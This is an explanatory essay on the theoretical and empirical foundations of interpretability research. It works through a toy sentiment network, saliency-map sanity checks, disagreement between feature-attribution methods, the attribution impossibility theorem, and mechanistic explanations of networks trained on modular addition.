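# How much theory and reproducible evidence interpretability research has, and what is missing

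## The claim that interpretability has minimal foundations, and how to test it

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a trained neural network behaves as it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. An engineer can inspect every weight and still not know why the network rejected a loan application or finished a sentence the way it did. Some researchers study how the outputs depend on the inputs. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the network's behaviour by the computation inside it.

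*Reliable interpretability requires integration of complexity-theoretic and experimental efforts*, a position paper in circulation by February 2026, argues that the field is "at a critical juncture, with a minimal foundation of theoretical and empirical results". The field does have a large literature. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found more than 20,000 related publications on Google Scholar from the preceding five years. An earlier version of the position paper, *Interpretability requires interaction and integration of complexity-theoretic and experimental efforts*, centres on the conditions under which anyone can "provably or otherwise reasonably guarantee" that the methods do what science and society need. The proposed remedy is to combine experiments with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.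 Adolfi's talk abstract, *On the integration of interpretability theory and experiment across AI*, describes the same combination in very similar words and extends it to the study of brains.

Interpretability has many publications, so the claim that its foundations are minimal only makes sense if it means that the field has few theorems about when a method works and few experimental findings that hold up when other researchers try to reproduce them. We can check this case by case, but we first need to define some terms.

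### A network with three neurons

Suppose a network reads film reviews and outputs a score, positive for a favourable review and negative for a hostile one. Its input is two numbers: p, the count of praising words, and n, the count of complaining words. A neuron is a small unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on one number. This network has three neurons, and they all read the same input side by side, which makes them a layer. Large networks stack dozens of layers, each reading the output of the one before. The number that a neuron passes on for a given input is its activation. Here the activations are

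- A = max(0, p − n)
- B = max(0, n − p)
- C = p + n

and the final score is A − B. The "max" means that the neuron outputs zero whenever its sum comes out negative. Two reviews give these values:

| Review | p | n | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Hostile | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | −3 |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. A probe on neuron C could tell without error whether a review contains five or more opinion words. This would correctly show what C encodes, but it would be misleading about how the network reaches its score, because the score does not depend on C. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, makes the general point that probes detect what a network encodes, whether or not the network uses it.

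Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a component. The researcher switches the component off, here by setting its activation to zero, and watches the output. Switching off C changes nothing, while switching off A lowers the warm review's score from 2 to 0. Switching off B doesn't affect the warm review, where B was already zero, but raises the hostile review's score from −3 to 0, so whether B appears to matter depends on which reviews the researcher tries. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. Putting B's value from the hostile review, 3, into the run on the warm review lowers the score from 2 to −1. This changes the verdict from positive to negative, which shows that B can carry a negative judgement into the output.

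Both interventions can give misleading results in a large network. When a researcher ablates an important component, a second pathway may compensate, so the ablation changes very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this "hydra effect" among the known failures.

Language models also have components called attention heads. A language model handles text in pieces. For each piece, an attention head computes how much weight to give the other pieces (in most chatbots, only the earlier ones) and brings over information from those with high weight. If the film network read raw text, a head could link "good" to a "not" just before it, so that the network would not count "not good" as praise. Researchers probe, ablate and patch heads much as they do neurons.

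An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computes. "The score is positive whenever a review contains praise" fits the warm review but fails on the hostile one, which has one praising word and a score of −3. A better explanation is that one neuron counts praise, another counts complaints, and the network subtracts the second count from the first. This predicts every score correctly, because the result is always p − n, but it is wrong about the mechanism. If it were right, ablating the praise neuron would change the warm review's score to −1, because only its one complaint would count. The score actually becomes 0. Since an explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its mechanism, a claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it specifies which of the two it concerns.

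### A field without an agreed goal

People used the word "interpretable" to mean several things, and faithfulness was only one of them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that had never been written down, or the term was ill-defined. The literature he read suggested the second, and he concluded that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning".

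Lipton found five goals behind the word "interpretability": trust in a model, clues to cause and effect in the world, confidence that a model will work in a new setting, useful information for someone making a decision, and a check on fairness. An explanation can serve one of these goals without serving another. A diagnostic model can help a doctor by showing similar past cases, which reveals nothing about its inner workings. Lipton also describes a model from earlier work that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. To prevent this, someone needed to know what the model had learned, and a list of similar cases might not have told them.

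Lipton distinguished transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction but may not show how the model made it. He also doubted the common belief that some types of model are inherently interpretable. A deep decision tree, or a linear model with very many inputs, can be harder for a person to follow than a compact neural network.

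A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim still saw "little consensus" on what interpretability is or how to measure it, and thought that existing evaluations largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain, or to present in understandable terms, to a human. They sorted evaluations into three kinds by how much human effort each requires. The most demanding tests the explanation with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The second gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input. The third uses no people and measures a proxy such as sparsity, which makes sense only if someone has already shown that the proxy tracks what people understand.

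This was an advance, but under this definition an explanation is judged by its effect on the audience. The wrong explanation of the film network, in which separate counters track praise and complaint, is easy to understand and would let a reader predict every score, so it would pass the prediction exercise.

Definitions remain scarce. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 papers on explainability from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three leading machine-learning conferences. It reports that 77% proposed a new method and 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The survey used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The team checked only 25 answers by hand, barely one per question, and agreed with 22 (88%). The 11% is therefore a rough figure, but even if the true share were three times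 as high, most of the papers would lack a definition. In June 2026, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) was still setting out what those two terms mean in physics alone.

### Six tests

If the field has no common goal, it makes more sense to assess particular results than the field as a whole. Six questions apply to each result: whether it is precisely defined, whether there is a proof of when the method works, whether the finding holds up against a null model, whether it replicates across seeds and teams, whether it generalises, and whether it beats a simpler method. The first two questions address the position paper's complaint about theory, and the other four address its complaint about evidence.

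A claim must be precise before evidence can show it is wrong. "Neuron A detects praise" is too vague to test. A does not activate on the hostile review, even though that review contains a word of praise, but a defender can always reply that A detects only the right sort of praise. A single review could disprove the claim that "A equals how many more praising words than complaining words the review contains". In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) thought the lack of such testable claims was the field's main obstacle. They particularly blamed the appeal of images, because a striking image makes people feel strongly that they understand a network whether or not it represents anything in that network.

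Proof is much rarer. For the film network, one line of algebra shows that A − B equals p − n for every possible review. A method for explaining networks needs a more general theorem, showing that it returns a correct explanation on networks of a given kind, with a given amount of data and computing time. Theoretical work does not always address this. Moshkovitz and colleagues put the share of papers with a theoretical emphasis at roughly 20%, but found that the theory typically dealt with matters peripheral to explainability.

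To test a method, researchers can run all of it on a null model, which is a system that lacks the mechanism in question, and see whether they still get an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous precedent for this test. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and some came out positive by chance.

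The paper repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. It feeds in 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for correlations between the activations and whether each sentence is positive or negative. At the usual significance threshold, about one comparison in twenty passes by chance, so some correlations appear significant. A simple probe on the same random network also reaches an accuracy that the paper calls nontrivial. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the spurious correlations. It is harder to rule out effects that are large compared with pure chance but ordinary compared with a random network. These arise because a random network still passes on much of its input in scrambled form, and a probe can pick up sentiment from the words themselves. When the paper tests probing results against randomised networks, some findings vanish and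 others shrink substantially. The paper rightly calls this test a low bar, because a result can pass it by depending on something learned in training even if the explanation is wrong.

Repetition means retraining the network with a new random seed and having other teams redo the analysis. The seed fixes the random choices in training, so a new one gives an independent network. If the film network is retrained this way, it may well learn separate counters for praise and complaint, with the same scores as before. The claim "Networks that rate reviews compute a surplus" would then be false, although it was true of the first network. Other teams matter because the analysis also involves choices. In neuroscience, research groups that analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question reached different results.

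An explanation generalises if it holds on inputs, or in models, that were not used to find it. Leavitt and Morcos relay an example of how this can fail. One popular technique generates the image that activates a neuron most strongly, and researchers take that image to show what the neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to random noise, the technique may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates the neuron in practice.

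The last test is whether an account does better than a baseline, the simplest rival method. A straight line fitted to a handful of reviews could predict the film network's scores without opening the network, so an account of its neurons has to offer something more, such as a correct forecast of what ablating A will do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* includes a similar checklist. A method should outperform standard alternatives such as prompting (rewording the instructions) and fine-tuning (further training), work across settings and seeds, and produce the intended effects without degrading the model's other capabilities.

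A scorecard from May 2026 applies a shorter list to four families of method. It asks whether their claims can be refuted, whether they reproduce, and whether they predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. No family passes on all three:

- Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of items from a learned dictionary, get "maybe" for refutability and prediction and fail on reproducibility.
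- Concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then compute their answer from those, pass on refutability, get "maybe" for reproducibility and fail on prediction.
- Attention, meaning explanations read off the weights of attention heads, fails on everything.
- Probing passes on reproducibility and gets "maybe" for the rest.

The scorecard's grades are its authors' judgements, not measurements, and some are better supported than others. The grade for sparse autoencoders is based on mixed results: they had some success where data were scarce or corrupted, but often failed on data unlike the training data. The grade for attention relies on Leavitt and Morcos's argument about seductive pictures, which concerns heatmaps and single neurons more than attention weights. The pass for probing needs the most care, because a probe can give the same answer on every run and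 still find sentiment in a network with random weights. Reproducibility without a null model is therefore little evidence that an explanation is true.

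## Feature attribution: axioms, randomised networks and an impossibility theorem

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The parts might be the pixels of an X-ray, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. Feature attribution is a good first case because it has both proofs and experiments, and they are relevant to each other.

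### Gradients and Shapley values

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The film network's score is p − n, so its gradient is +1 for praising words and −1 for complaining words. For an image classifier, researchers compute the gradient of the predicted class's score for every pixel and display the result as a picture called a saliency map. Bright pixels are those where a tiny change would alter the score most.

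A gradient can miss an input that matters. Suppose a model's output equals its input x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 5 the gradient is zero, although x produced the whole output. Other methods avoid this by comparing the input with a reference input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. (The literature calls this reference a baseline, but it is unrelated to the rival methods in the last section.) Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between them. In the example, with a reference of 0, the average gradient is 1/5 and the difference is 5, so the score is 1, which is the whole output.

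Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the m inputs of a model. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

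where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the formula amounts to switching the inputs on one at a time, recording how much each changes the output, and averaging over all orders.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

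- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the reference.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score.
- Null player: an input that never makes any difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The proof assumes a fixed v, so the scores are unique only for a given choice of reference. For the reference, SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, usually averages over examples from the training data. It also has to estimate the scores, because the number of sets doubles with every input (a later section covers the difficulty of these computations).

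Now take a function with two inputs, x1 OR x2, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The actual input is (1,1) and the reference is (0,0). Whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores one half. Yet switching off either input alone leaves the output at 1. Two other functions of the same inputs make useful comparisons:

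| Function | Output at (1,1) | Shapley value of each input | Output with one input switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 OR x2 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Exactly one of x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OR and AND get identical scores, although removing one input changes the output of AND but not of OR. In the last row, both inputs score zero, yet switching off either one changes the output. The scores satisfy all four axioms in every row, but a user can't predict from them what would happen if an input were missing.

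### Randomised networks

Whatever an attribution method is meant to measure, its output should depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

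Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter all over the image). Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network to make sharper pictures, failed. Its maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random, and after training on shuffled labels they still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together, also failed. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

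Integrated Gradients and the simpler method of multiplying each gradient by the input's value had mixed results. Randomising the top layers almost immediately removed all correlation between the new signed scores and the originals, but the maps still visibly showed the bird in the photograph. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero whatever the weights are, and the outline of a digit on a black background survives. A viewer could easily mistake that outline for evidence about the network.

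*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the test on images and text and found much the same pattern. Every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified gave different attributions when the weights were randomised.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for the trained network and reasonable for the random one. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant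 object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, as plain gradients did.

Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, but they had built the tasks so that they knew where the maps should point. Their result refutes the general claim that Guided BackProp ignores the network. On ordinary photographs, however, a user would still see nearly the same map from a network that had learned nothing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accordingly treats a failed check as a fact about a particular combination of method and task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model. They mainly worry that the test may be too weak, since both methods pass it once the task is suitable.

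### Methods that contradict each other

Many methods respond to the network's weights, so a user still has to choose among them, and the choice matters when they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared.

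The team then measured agreement among six methods, including Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Agreement varied enormously:

- On news articles, for most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. This is a strict measure, since a word that moves from third to fourth counts as a disagreement.
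- On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of the image. (A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.) Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the plain gradient, scoring single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.
- On records of criminal defendants with seven features each, the methods often shared most of their top five. They could hardly do otherwise, because any two sets of five chosen from seven have at least three members in common.

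Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, the plain gradient agreed with its smoothed version, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The film network shows how both groups can be correct. The warm review has three praising words and one complaining word. The gradient gives +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, because one more word of either kind would move the score by the same amount, in opposite directions. Integrated Gradients, with an empty review as the reference, gives +3 and −1, because praise contributed more to the review's score.

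The data scientists had no such account. In a separate online study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When they thought the two disagreed, they had to choose which to rely on and explain why. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned their own intuition about the case. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about daily practice, from 12 of 14 people, described an arbitrary rule or no solution. The 2024 journal version claims only that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

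Genomics allows a stricter test, because experiments can show which positions an explanation should highlight. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA at a short pattern of letters called a motif, and biologists have mapped many of the places where this happens. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, trained three models to predict binding for five transcription factors and applied five attribution methods to each. Averaged over models and factors, no two methods had a rank correlation above 0.4. The two methods that agreed best on the 20 most important positions shared about 13 of them, which is 0.494 of all the positions chosen by either method.

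How well the methods recovered the motif depended heavily on the protein. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, one of the three models, the median overlap between the highlighted stretch and the true motif exceeded 0.5 for every method on CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif. The median overlap was between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX, which the team had also picked as an easy case, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP.

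The last result could be due to the attribution methods or to what the model learned. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so the model may have used the overall mix of letters to predict binding correctly for more than 85% of test sequences. If it did, an attribution that points away from the motif could still be faithful to the model. The team also deleted the highest-scoring positions first and found that the predictions for these two proteins barely changed, whichever attribution method they used. They take this to mean that no method found what drives the predictions. But deleting a few letters would also have little effect on a model that relies on the overall mix. The benchmark therefore shows that the explanations are a poor guide to the biology of SP1 and TBP, but it doesn't show how well they describe the model.

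Most published work in the field could not have revealed any of this. Zhou, Huang and Li used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% used only one method each. Nearly half checked the results by eye, and fewer than 3% tested them in a laboratory.

### What the impossibility theorem says

Some participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues settled disagreements between methods by choosing the one with the better theory, and one participant preferred Integrated Gradients for its axioms. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in *PNAS*), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that choosing a method this way does not help answer some common questions.

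The impossibility theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. The theorem concerns how the output would respond if one feature of a particular example changed within a set range. For instance, a rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise her score, and a doctor might ask whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

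Consider two loan models that look only at income. The applicant earns 40 thousand, and the reference is someone who earns 70 thousand. Both models are straight lines between these points:

| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Score from model B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Any complete method must give income a score of +10 in both cases, because both models give the applicant 50 and the reference 40. But a raise of 5 thousand would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. The proof generalises this example by showing how to build a model with any chosen behaviour near the example and any chosen attribution, by adjusting what the model does further away.

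The formal result concerns a user who sees only the attribution and applies some rule to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that the rule recognises each behaviour correctly, in the worst case over all the models that might be in use. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality, with one half for each, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. The result has two main conditions. The reference must put some weight outside the range in question, as it does in the loan example, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

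Models like A and B are a worst case that training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and found the right answers by varying one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image results deserve less weight because each feature was a single pixel, and people seldom ask about one pixel. The tabular results are harder to dismiss and suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived models.

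Some conclusions about a model's behaviour remain possible despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change in the input, the plain gradient reliably distinguishes a feature that matters from one that doesn't, though complete and linear methods still have no such guarantee. A user who knows more about the model than the theorem assumes may also be able to draw valid conclusions. Users can also test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with enough trial inputs, a user can detect sensitivity to a feature with any desired level of certainty, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, with ten pixels of a possible watermark, about 20,000 trials identify over 90% of the models that react to it, with no false positives. The number of trials needed grows exponentially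 with the number of features examined together, so this is practical only for a few features at a time.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that when inputs are correlated, no method can rank all of them in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across models. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. The computer check confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions fit a given application.

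Axioms can thus single out one answer that does not address the user's question. Shapley's four axioms assign each input half the output of x1 OR x2, which is the right way to divide it fairly because the inputs have identical roles. Finding out whether the decision would survive the loss of x1 requires a different test, in which x1 is switched off.

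## Modular addition: a small network explained in full

Feature attribution scores a model's inputs but doesn't explain how the model computes its output from them. Researchers have explained that computation most completely for networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock because the count starts again after 12, so 10 plus 5 is 3 modulo 12.

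In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Its single layer has four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

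The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, had first reported such a delayed jump, now called grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which doesn't use a neural network.

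### Addition as rotation

The network adds by rotating points on a circle. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and place each number a on the circle at the angle 2πka/113. Adding 113 to a number brings it back to the same point, so the circle handles the wrap-around automatically. For each input, the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. It then combines the two inputs with the standard identities

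cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

where x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b. The attention heads and neurons compute the products. The last set of weights compares the result with each candidate answer c, whose angle is z:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

Since cos z and sin z are fixed for each candidate, the network can store them as weights, so this step needs only multiplication by those weights and addition. The result is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). It reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer. The final score is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

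The same calculation works by hand for modulus 5. Take a = 3 and b = 4, so the answer should be 2, because 7 is 5 more than 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 72°, which puts 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the angle of 2. The candidates score as follows:

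| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, and adding a second widens its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Modulo 113, a single frequency leaves almost no lead. With k = 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 with k = 35, so its total over the two frequencies is close to zero.

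### Evidence from the weights

Fourier analysis breaks any pattern into waves of different frequencies. For numbers modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and a network that had only memorised its training pairs should use many of them. Nanda and colleagues found that the stored values for the inputs noticeably contained only six, and that the later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They then fitted the formula for the score, with one coefficient per frequency, to all 1.4 million scores the network can produce. The five coefficients explained 95% of the variance.

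The ablation results were consistent with the formula. The team measured how each ablation changed the loss, a penalty that approaches zero as a network puts all its probability on the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. When the team replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3%.

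Knowing the frequencies let them track how far the algorithm had developed at each point in training, with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the network uses only the key frequencies, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. In the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually coming to rely on the algorithm, although its ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers.

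*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and apply them retroactively. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and so doesn't need the finished network, but it still requires knowing the algorithm. They also could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this theory they predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution loses it after further training on much less data.

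### A second algorithm on the same circles

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply the inputs. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, but only the kind with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which the team named Clock. They named the other algorithm Pizza.

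Pizza takes the average of the two points on the circle. This average lies halfway between them in direction, and the further apart they are, the closer it lies to the centre. The direction determines the answer, but the distance from the centre carries over into the score. For modulus p, the two formulas are

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

In the modulus-5 example, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2. With k = 1, Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases, while Pizza gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 and only 0.31 for 0 + 2. Pizza does worst when the two numbers being added are at nearly opposite points of the circle, and it compensates by combining several circles. With all but one circle removed, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles left, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got every sum right.

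When the team isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A wrong formula can therefore fit quite well, which matters for the robustness checks by Nanda and colleagues. They counted a network as using a variant of their algorithm although their formula explained only 64% of the variance in its scores. It would be hard to separate the Clock and Pizza algorithms with Fourier analysis and frequency ablations, since both use circles and a handful of frequencies. Testing whether the right answer's score depended on the difference a − b did separate them. On a scale where 1 means no dependence, the Clock network got 0.85 and the Pizza network 0.17.

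*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied this measure to networks that learned addition modulo 31 under several learning rules. Every run scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so none appeared to use the Pizza algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract account that covers both Clock and Pizza. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock and Pizza have different scoring formulas but are the same algorithm in this account, so whether networks "learn the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the claim includes.

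### Two accounts of shuffling

The numbers on a clock form a group, a set of operations that can be chained together and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another, since one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to identify the single shuffle equivalent to doing two in a row. They concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with every candidate. In the special case of modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. In their main network, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Ablating the product in the more important family raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

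Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up and reached "completely different conclusions". In their account, each neuron sorts shuffles by facts such as where a particular card ends up, and activates only when the combined shuffle does not put that card in a particular position. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of card and position, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards. This team also intervened on its networks and got results that fitted its account, so both groups had experimental support and the experiments did not show which explanation was right.

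### Explanations scored by proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter way to score an explanation, by measuring how much it shortens a proof about the network. For example, to prove that the film network gives a positive score whenever praise outnumbers complaints, for counts from 0 to 100, someone could run all 10,201 combinations. If they know that the network computes p − n, praise minus complaints, they can check a few weights instead.

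In general, the proof is a program that reads the weights and returns an accuracy the network is certain to reach. The program may use the explanation to take shortcuts, but it must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is false. It therefore assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers the accuracy as much as possible. A good explanation lets the program guarantee a high accuracy with little computation.

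The team tested this on 151 networks trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The team wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used this explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
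| Use more of it (best version) | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls in the last row because the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of one type, networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to get higher guarantees, though the relationship was loose.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to examine the dispute about shuffling. They trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. For every network, the proof based on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed a minimum accuracy of only 0%. Wu and colleagues also could not get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account, which had left the multiplication step unexplained.

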